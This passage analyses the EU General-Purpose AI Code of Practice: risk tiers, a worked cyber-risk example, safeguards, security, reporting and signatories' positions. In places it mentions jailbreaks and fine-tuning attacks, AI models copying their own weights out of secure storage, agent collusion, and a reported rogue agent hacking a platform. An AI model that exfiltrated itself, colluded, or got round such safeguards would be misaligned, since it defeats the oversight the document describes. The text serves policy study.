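In this example, a company has a new model that is much better at programming than its last one. The company, the model and all the figures below are invented, except for the lowest tier, which is METR's. A model reaches that tier if it can succeed half the time at hacking tasks that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

The company's Framework has three tiers for cyber offence. A model reaches Tier 1 at eight hours, Tier 2 at 40 hours and Tier 3 at 160 hours. The company releases a Tier 1 model with ordinary filters and monitoring, and a Tier 2 model only if the estimated risk is "moderate" or lower. It would not release a Tier 3 model to the public. Its previous model was in Tier 1.

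**Scenario.** A criminal group with some technical skill uses the model to break into a hospital network, destroy the backups and demand a ransom. The damage exceeds €100 million.

**Evaluation.** The testers give the model 60 hacking tasks of different lengths. With simple instructions, it solves half of the tasks that take an expert 12 hours. With better tools, more computing time and its refusals removed, it solves half of those that take 24 hours. External evaluators, working for 20 business days, raise this to 26 hours. The company uses the highest figure.

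The Framework doubles the measured time to allow for abilities the testers missed. The result is 52 hours, so the company treats the model as Tier 2. If the company had chosen to multiply by 1.5 instead, the result would have been 39 hours and the model would have stayed in Tier 1.

The company estimates that there will be 40 serious attempts a year to use the model for such an attack, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, as the company assumes, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33 per cent. In tests, the company's filters stop three-quarters of the attempts, which would leave ten a year and reduce the chance to 1 − 0.99^10, or just under 10 per cent.

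**Risk matrix.** For damage above €100 million, the company rates the risk as follows:

| Chance in a year | Rating |
|---|---|
| Below 1 per cent | Low |
| 1 to 10 per cent | Moderate |
| Above 10 per cent | High |

The safety margin also has to cover the possibility that the filters work less well in practice. The company assumes that 20 attempts get through instead of ten, which raises the chance to about 18 per cent, so the model, which seemed to qualify as moderate, is rated high.

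The company cannot release the model as planned, so it decides to offer the advanced hacking functions only to security firms whose identity it has checked, and repeats the assessment. It now expects four attempts a year to get through, and doubles that to eight as a safety margin. The chance of a successful attack is about 8 per cent, which rates as moderate. The company can therefore release the restricted version if the model's other risks and its overall risk are also acceptable.

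The code dictated some of these steps, but the company chose almost every number:

| Step | What the code requires | What the company chose |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Cyber offence, for every model | Nothing |
| Scenario | An appropriate number, in appropriate detail | Criminals attacking a hospital |
| Evaluation | State-of-the-art tests that match the attackers' skill, plus external evaluators | The 60 tasks and the 50 per cent success rate |
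| Estimate | Probability and severity | Forty attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance |
| Tiers | Measurable, based on capabilities, with one the model has not reached | Eight, 40 and 160 hours |
| Safety margin | An allowance for changes in the model, weak tests and failing safeguards | Doubling in both cases |
| Decision | No release unless the risk is acceptable | "Moderate" is acceptable |

Small changes in these choices would have reversed the first decision. The company could have released the model without restrictions if "high" had begun at 20 per cent instead of 10, or if it had put the chance of success per attempt at 0.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. It is hard to see what evidence anyone could use to distinguish a 0.5 per cent chance from a 1 per cent chance for a model nobody has used yet.

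### How much guidance companies get

This uncertainty underlies the complaint that the code sets out what companies must do but not how. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviews more than 40 regulatory documents and concludes that the European rules "provide no concrete methodology" for measuring systemic risk. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, from the law firm Paul, Weiss, also finds "limited detail" on the systemic-risk framework. By contrast, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, credits the code with turning the Act's general requirements into "concrete standards".

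Which view is right depends on the stage of the process. The code is fairly concrete about testing. It covers sample sizes, repeated runs, keeping test questions out of the training data, the testers' qualifications and the access they need. Kyrychenko and colleagues give it too little credit for this. They also rely partly on a draft, including its requirement for an "unacceptable" tier, which the final text does not contain.

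Their criticism is much stronger about turning a test score into a probability of harm. In the example, nothing in the code helps the company get from "solves 26-hour tasks" to "1 per cent per attempt". The chairs could not have copied an established method, because specialists were still working on one well after the code came out. The report by Jackson and colleagues on cyber thresholds dates from January 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the industry body's first report on applying such frameworks to one particular risk, came out a month later.

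Prescribing a method in July 2025 would probably have committed companies to a poor one. It makes more sense to add guidance as the research improves. In a statement released with the code and reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs called for regular updates, for example every two years, and for continuing guidance from the AI Office on how to comply in light of new developments. The Office can give this guidance without revising the code, because signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance on the Act.

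### Who decides what is acceptable

Better methods would not settle how much risk is too much. Companies judge their models against "their own pre-determined acceptance criteria" (Verfassungsblog, 2025). They lose revenue every week they delay a release, so they have a clear incentive to be lenient. ALLAI warns of a "dangerous sliding scale" and objects that the idea of an acceptable systemic risk is new to the AI Act.

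The second objection is weak. Article 9 of the Act already requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce the remaining risk to a level they judge acceptable. No developer can release an advanced model without any risk, so someone has to decide how much is tolerable. The better objection is that the company that profits from the release makes this decision alone, without any say from the people who bear the risk.

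The code requires the company to make written commitments and explain its choices. The company must justify to the AI Office how its tiers ensure that risks are acceptable. In its Model Report, which the Office normally receives by the time of release, it must give detailed reasons for accepting the model's risks, including the safety margin, and describe what would undermine those reasons. On request, it must also provide records of its key decisions and explain why it chose a particular method.

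In the example, these duties would require the company to explain why it doubled the measured time, why it put the limit at 10 per cent, and why it believed the checks on security firms would work, rather than simply announce that the risk was moderate. Because the tiers are measurable, the AI Office could also compare the test results with the 40-hour line and see whether the company had followed its own rules. This is an improvement on earlier practice. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that companies' thresholds for acceptable risk had been almost universally undefined.

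CSET was only partly right to argue that setting the criteria in advance prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. A company may update its Framework whenever that is appropriate, and the code does not clearly require a waiting period between an update and the next release. In the example, the company could see the 26-hour result, change its multiplier from 2 to 1.5, and treat the model as Tier 1. It would have to record the change and the reason in a changelog, which the AI Office would see within five business days. An official would surely notice the timing, but the model might already be on the market.

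Competition creates pressure for changes of this kind. Some Frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses that might let a company relax its approach because a competitor has released a capable but possibly unsafe model. The reasoning is that one more dangerous model adds little danger once a similar one is available. The argument has some force for a single company, but if every company accepts it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office told signatories on 17 July 2026 that they should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

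The code itself gives little support to marginal-risk arguments. Under the code, a company judges whether the risks stemming from its own model are acceptable. The lighter path allows comparison only with a model that the company has no reason to think unsafe, which would rule out a competitor's reckless release.

The hardest problem is that the code never defines "acceptable". A company has to show that its criteria keep risk at an acceptable level, but those criteria also determine which level is acceptable. European certification rules for airliners aim to keep catastrophic system failures to around one in a billion flight hours, so a manufacturer and a regulator can argue about whether a design meets that figure. An AI company and the AI Office have no such figure. Aircraft engineers also have decades of failure data to make their figure meaningful, and there is not yet comparable data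 for loss of control over AI.

The gap is widest for overall risk, which the company must also judge acceptable. It might rate cyber offence as "moderate", manipulation as "moderate" and biological weapons as "low", but the code offers no method for combining these ratings. Even if each risk is acceptable on its own, the company could reasonably argue either that the combined risk is acceptable or that it is too high.

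The AI Office can still reject a weak justification, because Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risk whatever their Frameworks permit. To make a rejection convincing, the Office needs staff who can repeat a company's tests and produce their own estimate of the risk. The chairs recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and recruiting far more aggressively, with higher pay for technical experts.

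## The final text: mitigation, security, reporting and internal responsibility

A signatory that finds a model's risks unacceptable has to reduce them and assess the model again. Commitments 5 to 10 of the Safety and Security chapter cover how the signatory reduces risk and protects the model from theft, what it reports, and who is responsible internally. Some of these duties set deadlines in days or list technical measures, while others state only an aim and leave the signatory to choose how to meet it.

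### Safeguards in and around the model

Commitment 5 contains a single measure, which requires the company's safeguards to be appropriate. Samwald and colleagues specify that this includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Their two examples are jailbreaks, in which a user words a request so that the model ignores its restrictions, and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the model further to remove them.

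The chapter doesn't define "sufficiently", and whether a safeguard meets that standard depends heavily on how persistent the attacker is. Suppose a filter lets through 1 per cent of dangerous requests. Someone who tries once will almost always fail, but someone who tries 300 different wordings has a 1 − 0.99^300 chance of getting through, or about 95 per cent, if the attempts are independent. A company that relies on the 1 per cent figure has tested its filter only against attackers who make few attempts.

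The chapter lists eight kinds of safeguard as examples, none compulsory. Some are routine, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and training the model to refuse certain requests. Others are still largely research projects, such as techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". Compliance with a compulsory list would have been easier to check, but the list would have aged quickly, and a company could have adopted every safeguard on it without making its model safe.

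The company must also take account of how it releases the model. This matters most for developers that let anyone download a model's parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the parameters can run the model without the developer's filters, and nobody can recall the copies. The developer therefore has to rely on safeguards built into the model, such as leaving certain material out of the training data, or withhold the parameters at first.

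Another example is staged access, in which vetted users get the model, or its riskier functions, before anyone else. This can reduce risk, but it creates versions that need their own tests. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, found that biological risk evaluations have mostly covered the standard public release and have covered "trusted access" programmes less consistently. Under the code, the company must at least tell the AI Office which versions exist and how their risks and safeguards differ.

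One safeguard can also weaken another. Training a model on examples of bad behaviour to stop it, for instance, may make any bad behaviour that remains harder to spot. The company must describe such limitations to the AI Office. The preamble also encourages precise safeguards, such as blocking help with biological weapons while keeping the model useful to medical researchers, and acknowledges that these take more work.

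### Guarding the model against theft

None of these safeguards helps much if someone steals the model's parameters. Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity without specifying an attacker. Commitment 6 partly fills that gap by requiring each company to set a Security Goal that identifies the attackers its defences should stop.

Every security goal must cover outside attackers and insiders. The outside attacker is a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. The glossary's examples of insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models that copy their own parameters out of secure storage.

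This minimum covers only non-state groups, so it excludes foreign intelligence services. The company must add any "other expected threat actors", considering its models' current and expected capabilities. A developer of one of the world's most capable models would struggle to argue that no government wants to steal it. But the chapter does not describe a state attacker's skills or budget, so two companies could both include governments in their goals and prepare for very different attacks.

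Appendix 4 lists 25 security objectives, each with at least one measure for achieving it. Many of the measures are ordinary good practice, such as multi-factor authentication, regular software updates and filters for suspicious emails. Others are specific to AI models:

- a register of every device and location where the company stores parameters;
- at least 256-bit encryption of parameters in storage and in transit, as appropriate;
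- a check at least every six months on which people and programs may access them;
- limits on how fast data can leave an interface, which slow down the copying of a very large file;
- isolated environments, known as sandboxes, that make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere.

Companies can replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For example, the appendix recommends confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data during processing. A company whose chips don't support this might instead isolate the relevant machines from every outside network, but it would have to explain to the AI Office why the substitute works. Companies can also phase in the required measures as a model becomes more capable.

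The rules on outside checks are weaker for security than for model evaluations. Independent evaluators normally have to test a model's capabilities before release, but a company needs an independent review of its security only if its own expertise is inadequate. The company judges this first, and a security team that lacks expertise may not realise that it does.

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This reasoning is sound for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. If a developer intends to publish a model, the security duties last until it releases the parameters.

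The exemption doesn't specify how to compare models that are good at different things. A model might be worse than the best downloadable one at programming and mathematics but better at designing viruses, which would make it well worth stealing. Since signatories have agreed to read the chapter in light of its purpose, the sensible reading is that a model qualifies only if it is inferior in every capability relevant to systemic risk.

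The exemption also covers sabotage, where the argument about theft does not work. Appendix 4 includes checks for tampering with training data. If an insider tampered with a weaker model that millions of people use, a better free model would not protect those users. Article 55 has no such exemption, so the law still requires the developer to have adequate cybersecurity, but the code gives no guidance on what that means for an exempt model.

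### The Model Report

Before releasing a model, the company writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The central part of the report is the company's justification for accepting the model's risks. The company must also explain how it made this decision and whether outsiders, including external evaluators, influenced it.

Much of the rest is evidence for that justification. The company must provide all test results relevant to the risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and compare the results with human performance where possible. It must also compare the model's risks with and without safeguards. This comparison is especially useful to a regulator because it shows how much the model's safety depends on filters that someone might bypass.

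The company also has to describe how it wants the model to behave: the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation begins). If the model later does something unexpected, the AI Office can check whether the company intended it.

In part of the report, the company must give the Office information that few regulators get from companies before a product exists. It must outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so, and how later versions may differ. It must also describe developments that materially change the risks, such as a much more efficient design or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

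The AI Office receives its copy by the time of release, and the developer may redact only what national security law requires. An American company that has tested its model against classified information about nuclear weapons might need to make such redactions, for example. Smaller companies can give less detail.

If the company uses the extension of 15 business days, its interim report needs to cover only the reasons for release and any material changes in the risks. For three weeks, the Office may therefore have the company's conclusion but not most of the test results behind it, while people are already using the model.

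The company must update the report when it has good reason to think the report's justification no longer holds. New tools, extra computing power, a serious incident or a better way of testing can be grounds for an update. If the company deliberately changes the model, for instance by letting it operate a computer, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It must make other updates within a "reasonable" time. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with the exceptions mentioned earlier.

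### What the public sees

Most of this information goes only to the AI Office.

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full text within five business days of approval | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model Report | Full text by release, or up to 15 business days later | A summary on the same condition, and none for a model that is similarly safe or safer |
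| Incident reports | Initial, intermediate and final reports | No duty to publish |
| Detailed records of the model's design, tests and safeguards | On request, for at least ten years after release | No duty to publish |
| Reports by external evaluators | Available reports, within the limits of confidentiality | Whatever the evaluators publish |

CSET objected that such limited disclosure "significantly reduces the extent of public scrutiny". Publishing a full Model Report, however, could show attackers where the safeguards are weakest and competitors how the model works. Companies may also be franker with a regulator that has to keep their information confidential. These are good reasons to remove sensitive passages, which the chapter already permits, but they don't justify letting a company publish nothing because it has decided that a summary is unnecessary.

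Developers have no duty to publish incident reports, and this may matter even more. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the model's developer must tell the authorities, but the chapter does not require it to warn other hospitals or the firms that have built products on the model.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that even the regulator misses important judgements by providers, such as when a test is conclusive or when to stop testing. These judgements affect how safe a model is, but providers do not have to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

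This is too strong for signatories, which have to show the AI Office records of their key decisions on request. The Office sent its first formal requests for information under the Act on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But an official has to know which decision to ask about, and the public cannot request the records, so a taxonomy could still be useful.

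### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. The table shows the arrangement the chapter presents as sufficient for a large company.

| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages risk | A committee of the board or an independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to incidents | Executives in charge of research or products |
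| Support and monitoring | Help and check those executives, and carry out risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate | For example, the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

The head of research knows the model best and can change it fastest, so it makes sense for that person to manage its risks. But the head of research also wants to release the model. The chief risk officer has no product to launch, so can object more freely, and the auditor checks them both. Banks divide responsibility in much the same way.

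A company that adopts this arrangement is presumed to have met this measure of the code. This is much narrower than a presumption of conformity, because it doesn't establish that the company has complied with the Act. A company can instead choose another arrangement and explain why it suits the company's structure. In a smaller company, a single board member may have primary responsibility for oversight.

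The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, examines how companies should interpret Commitment 8. It concentrates on the division of responsibilities, which it considers most in need of clarification. It looks at the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of each provision. It also draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and on two principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (preferring the reading that makes a rule effective in practice).

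These methods can lead to different answers. Suppose a company's chief risk officer reports to the head of research. A literal reading seems to allow this, because the risk officer does not run research. But the rule is meant to ensure that someone can challenge the research department, and a person whose boss runs that department may hesitate to do so. A reading based on purpose, or on *effet utile*, would count against the arrangement.

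The Commission's document gives companies a list of priorities and a detailed checklist for allocating responsibilities. These should help, although the document appeared nearly three months after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. It contains recommendations rather than formal guidelines, so companies may depart from it. But signatories have promised to follow the AI Office's guidance, so a signatory that ignored the checklist would at least need a good explanation.

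The board must also see that the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power, because job titles alone achieve little. Computing power matters because a safety team may need the same scarce chips that the product team wants for its next launch. The duty to promote a healthy risk culture is much vaguer. Possible signs of such a culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel able to raise concerns, and pay that does not reward excessive risk-taking.

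### When something goes wrong

The Act requires companies to report serious incidents without "undue delay", and Commitment 9 sets specific deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. It may miss these deadlines only in exceptional circumstances.

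The period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be weeks after the harm. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm triggers the duty, so the company can't wait for proof. Under the chapter, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make lawyers less wary of early reports.

Commitment 9 partly addresses harm involving models built into other companies' products. A developer must report an incident if its model's involvement led to the harm "directly or indirectly", even if another firm built the product. To find such cases, the developer must search sources such as police reports, news and social media, and tell customers and users how to report incidents.

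The developer also has to collect information before any incident occurs. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission considers this essential. The relevant records are often scattered across several firms, and some may no longer exist by the time the developer learns of an incident.

It is still unclear whether the theft of a model counts as a serious incident. The Act's definition does not mention it, but the code's five-day rule does. The glossary gives priority to definitions in the Act, so a company whose model was stolen but not yet misused might argue that it had nothing to report. The AI Office could answer that the theft was itself serious harm to property. A company would be wise to report it, since hiding the theft of a dangerous model would be very hard to defend later.

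The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the Act also leaves much of its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined, which companies have widely criticised. That September, the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, but it did not cover the duty in Article 55. Developers of models with systemic risk received a reporting form instead. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the form to 4 November 2025 and notes that its fields match the information required by Commitment 9.

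### An example: a hospital attack

Suppose criminals steal a security firm's account with an AI developer and use the developer's model to break into a hospital's computer systems. They destroy patient records, and the hospital has to turn away emergency cases for nine days.

| Date | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The attack takes place, but the developer does not know about it |
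| 8 March | Investigators tell the developer that the attackers used its model |
| 10 March | Two-day limit, if this was a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 13 March | Five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 18 March | Ten-day limit, if the attack led to a patient's death |
| 23 March | Fifteen-day limit, if it led to other serious harm |
| 7 April | First update, if the developer sent its initial report on 10 March |
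| 5 May | Second update |
| 20 May | The developer finishes its corrective measures, so the incident counts as resolved |
| 19 July | Last day for the final report |

The developer has to choose a deadline before it has all the facts. The hospital reopened its emergency department, which suggests the disruption was reversible, but some records are permanently lost. If the developer assumes it has five days and the authorities later decide that the two-day limit applied, its report will be late. It is safer to report on 10 March and correct the details afterwards, which the code allows.

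The initial report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved, what evidence links the model to the attack, how the developer is responding, and what the developer recommends the authorities do. The developer can note that some facts are still missing. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

The final report adds the root cause. In this case the developer would have to explain what the criminals asked the model to do, what it produced, and why the checks on the account failed. It would also report any related patterns it had noticed, such as earlier attempts that nearly succeeded. The developer must keep the records for at least five years.

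The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, but the code sets no deadline for resolving it. A developer can count an incident as resolved once it has taken corrective measures to repair the harm where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. Until then, it can keep sending updates, and the full explanation may not arrive for a very long time. In the meantime, the AI Office can use its own powers to demand information.

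### Which duties are easy to enforce

The duties in the chapter differ in what an official would have to check. Some are fixed rules, such as the reporting deadlines or the requirement to keep records for ten years. Others are outcome standards, such as that safeguards be sufficiently robust or that risks be acceptable. The rest are process duties, which require a company to do certain work, such as writing risk scenarios or appointing someone to monitor risk.

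**Fixed rules** are the easiest to check. If the developer in the example learned of the attack on 8 March and reported it on 20 March, an official needs only those two dates to see that it missed the five-day limit. But finding out when the developer learned of the attack may require internal emails, and a company could gain time by investigating slowly. A report can also arrive on time but contain very little. As with any broken commitment in the code, a missed deadline is only evidence that the company infringed the Act.

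Outcome standards come closest to what the law is meant to achieve. A company can't satisfy them with paperwork, and they leave it free to adopt better methods. But the AI Office may have to break a safeguard, or find someone who can, to show before an accident that it is too weak. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, who have to deal with some of the world's richest companies.

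GovAI also found that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk, so officials can't simply compare their results. Enforcement becomes easier after a visible failure. If a student gets round a safeguard in an afternoon, the company will have trouble arguing that the safeguard was robust. Even then, "sufficiently robust" does not mean unbreakable, and for some harms, enforcement after a failure would come far too late.

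Process duties leave evidence that the Office can request, such as the scenarios, the minutes of a risk committee or the name of the chief risk officer. A company has failed in its duty if this evidence doesn't exist, but it is much harder to tell from the evidence whether anyone took the duty seriously. A risk committee, for example, might meet every month and approve everything put in front of it. The duty to promote a healthy risk culture is the hardest to check, because an official could hardly prove a breach without help from people inside the company.

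The security rules avoid some of these problems by setting both an outcome and a default way to achieve it. An official can check whether a company encrypts its stored parameters, which takes far less work than trying to steal them. A company that uses another method must explain why that method achieves the same objective. Similarly, under Commitment 8, a company can adopt the recommended division of responsibilities or justify its own.

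The rest of the chapter could use more of this. For example, it could name a standard set of jailbreak tests that a company must run unless it has something better. The tests would need frequent updates, but companies would stay free to innovate, and the AI Office could compare their results.

### Agents built on models

All these duties apply to a model, but people increasingly use models in agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. An agent might read emails, write and run programs, and buy things. Its behaviour depends on its tools, permissions and setting as well as on the model. In July 2026, as Stan reported, a rogue OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

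Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on three assumptions that agents undermine: that a regulator can tell where a model or system begins and ends at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each firm involved has a clear role. They illustrate the difficulty with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. A later version, with better models and oversight tools, did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

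The losses were trivial, and a shop does not pose a systemic risk, but the experiment shows why a good result in one setting may not predict what happens in another. A developer can test its model thoroughly, a second firm can then connect it to new tools, and a third may give the agent access to its bank account. If something goes wrong, each firm may know only part of what happened, and only the model's developer has duties under the chapter.

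The chapter focuses on models but also takes some account of the conditions in which they operate. In the preamble, signatories recognise that they should take account of the software around a model and the computing power available to it, as far as they can foresee them. The chapter also has a rule on giving models realistic tools during tests. The search for risks covers a model's autonomy, its access to tools and its interactions with other AI systems, including possible collusion or conflict between them.

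The European Commission's FAQ cites several of these provisions to argue that the rules already cover agents. It also cites techniques for making groups of agents safer, such as ways to identify each agent or special protocols for communication between them, which the code lists as an example of a safeguard. That safeguard is optional, and the Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

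The duties that continue after release may be more useful. If a developer offers its own agent, it must monitor the model as part of that agent. New tools or a material change in how people use the model can require a new assessment and an updated Model Report. These duties address much of the objection that a model's risks change over time.

It works less well when another firm builds the agent. The developer must consider how others use similar models only if it knows about that use, and must describe how products integrate its model only "insofar as" it is aware of this. The preamble encourages developers to make information-sharing agreements with other firms, but the chapter cannot oblige those firms to do so.

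The gap is widest when agents from different developers interact. Suppose one company's agent negotiates prices for buyers and another's for sellers, and together they cause a market to crash. Each developer must consider such interactions when it looks for risks in its own model, and must report a serious incident involving its model. But neither has to test the two agents together, and neither is likely to have the access to do so.

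## Approval, signature and refusal in summer 2025

The code came out on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties it covers began to apply on 2 August. In that time, companies had to decide whether to sign a text the Commission had not yet approved. Most large American and European developers signed it, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused.

### From publication to the first list

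The French developer Mistral AI was the first to commit to the code. OpenAI followed on 11 July, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). On 17 July, the AI Office issued a general invitation to sign, published in the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Office offered signatories "streamlined compliance" and said it would name them publicly on 1 August. Companies could sign at any time, but the Office asked existing providers to sign before then so that it would know who intended to follow the code when the duties began.

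The Commission was still publishing related documents while companies decided whether to sign. Its guidelines on who has to comply came out on 18 July, a day after the invitation. According to Skadden's *EU's General-Purpose AI Obligations Are Now in Force, With New Guidance* (2025), the compulsory form for summarising training data followed on 24 July. Companies had the full set for only eight days before the list of signatories appeared. This hardly mattered to OpenAI or Google, which knew the rules covered them, but a small developer near the compute threshold had good reason to wait.

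Companies also took fairly little risk by waiting to sign. When the European Commission announced the code, it said the AI Office could enforce the rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones. A company could wait a year, watch how the Office treated the signatories, and sign before anyone could fine it.

Even so, the first list of signatories was respectable. Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) that about 26 companies had signed by 1 August.

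### The adequacy assessments

The AI Office and the AI Board assessed the code separately. Both endorsed it on 1 August, the day before the duties began to apply, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*.

According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission found in its opinion that the code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission counted twelve commitments across the three chapters, ten of them in the Safety and Security chapter, and approved of the code's clear objectives, its form for documenting models, and its appendices on types of risk and ways to reduce them.

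On testing, the Commission pointed to the chapter's use of adversarial tests and simulations. It also noted that evaluations must be reproducible and inform the decision on whether a risk is acceptable, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. This was the easiest part to approve, because Article 55 requires adversarial testing and the chapter covers testing in the most detail.

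The Commission also expressed reservations in its opinion, observing that the code has no formal key performance indicators. It accepted the reporting commitments, especially those on systemic risk, as adequate for the time being. The Commission had criticised the first disinformation code for lacking such indicators, but like the chairs in March, it was willing to do without them in this code. It left open the option of asking for more later.

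The other reservation concerned copyright. Following the code does not release a company from its wider obligations under EU law, so a developer could keep every commitment in the Copyright chapter and still lose a lawsuit by a publisher.

The Commission may reassess its finding that the code is adequate. It expects the AI Office to monitor the code and coordinate updates at least every two years. New technology, new risks or experience with enforcement could prompt a revision.

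The finding does not mean that any company's safeguards are good enough, or that the Commission agrees with the level of risk a company has chosen to accept.

It is also doubtful whether the Board could have asked for changes. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI had offered to sign "subject to the current version being formally approved by the AI Board", so it would have been free to reconsider if the Board had demanded a stricter text.

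### Why companies signed

OpenAI presented the code as close to what it already did. It cited its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities first published in 2023; its system cards, which describe new models and their tests; and its network of outside testers. Most of the announcement, however, was about business. OpenAI said EU countries were among its largest markets and used the announcement to launch a European campaign covering data centres, schools and funds for start-ups. It also asked for simpler rules, mainly on behalf of smaller European firms.

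Anthropic's reasons had more to do with safety. It had long argued that developers should have to document how they identify, assess and reduce risks, and it welcomed the code as a baseline for this. The Framework that the code requires would build on Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, which links stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also valued flexibility, because it expected methods of risk assessment to keep changing. It had revised its own policy several times in under two years, for example to clarify which attackers one of its security standards was meant to stop.

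Anthropic wanted "third-party organizations like the Frontier Model Forum" to help establish common safety practices and testing standards. The Forum is the industry's own body, so "third-party" overstates its independence. Its technical work may well be useful, but the code's definition of the state of the art goes, by design, beyond what developers accept among themselves.

Signing seemed to require little change from either company, because both already had a policy of roughly the right kind. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence that the code would change what they did. A company can rewrite or abandon its own policy whenever it likes, but the code added commitments to send a regulator an unredacted copy and to explain each change.

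Google was less enthusiastic. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it acknowledged that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the early drafts had, but warned that the Act and the code could still slow AI development in Europe. It was concerned about departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

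The second worry is a little odd, since the code gives the AI Office no power to approve a model before release. Google may have meant the time that outside testing and the Model Report would take. The third worry is easier to understand, although the Office must keep what it receives confidential. Google said it hoped the code, "as applied", would give Europeans prompt access to new tools, and promised to work with the AI Office to keep it proportionate. It evidently expected to keep arguing about the code's meaning after signing.

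Microsoft took longer to commit. On 18 July its president said only that it would probably sign (Reuters, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*, 2025). The technology trade association CCIA Europe complained that the code "imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers" (Axios, *EU lays out the rules for complying with its AI regime*, 2025).

### xAI and the one-chapter signature

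Elon Musk's company xAI announced on 31 July that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were clearly an overreach (The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025)).

xAI thus accepted the chapter with ten commitments and declined the two short ones. This fits what one source had told Corporate Europe Observatory about the drafting, that companies fought much harder over copyright than over systemic risk. It also suggests that the systemic-risk duties, for all the complaints about them, were not what a reluctant company found hardest to accept.

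It was not clear that a company could sign only the systemic-risk part, because Article 56(7) provides only for the reverse case, in which a company leaves that part out. The answer depended largely on whether the Commission had published one code or three. The three chapters were written separately, which suggests three codes, and a company could presumably sign any of them. But each chapter describes itself as part of a single code, and the signature form committed a company to that code while reserving a right to opt out. If there was only one code, a company that followed a single chapter might not have been adhering to the code at all, and could have lost the right to rely on any of it.

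The European Commission set the rule for partial signing in its guidelines of 18 July and repeated it in its questions and answers on signing. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of easier proof "in that respect", so the loss is limited to that chapter. xAI can use the code to show that it meets Article 55 but has to prove compliance with the transparency and copyright duties by other means. By the same logic, a company could sign the Copyright chapter alone.

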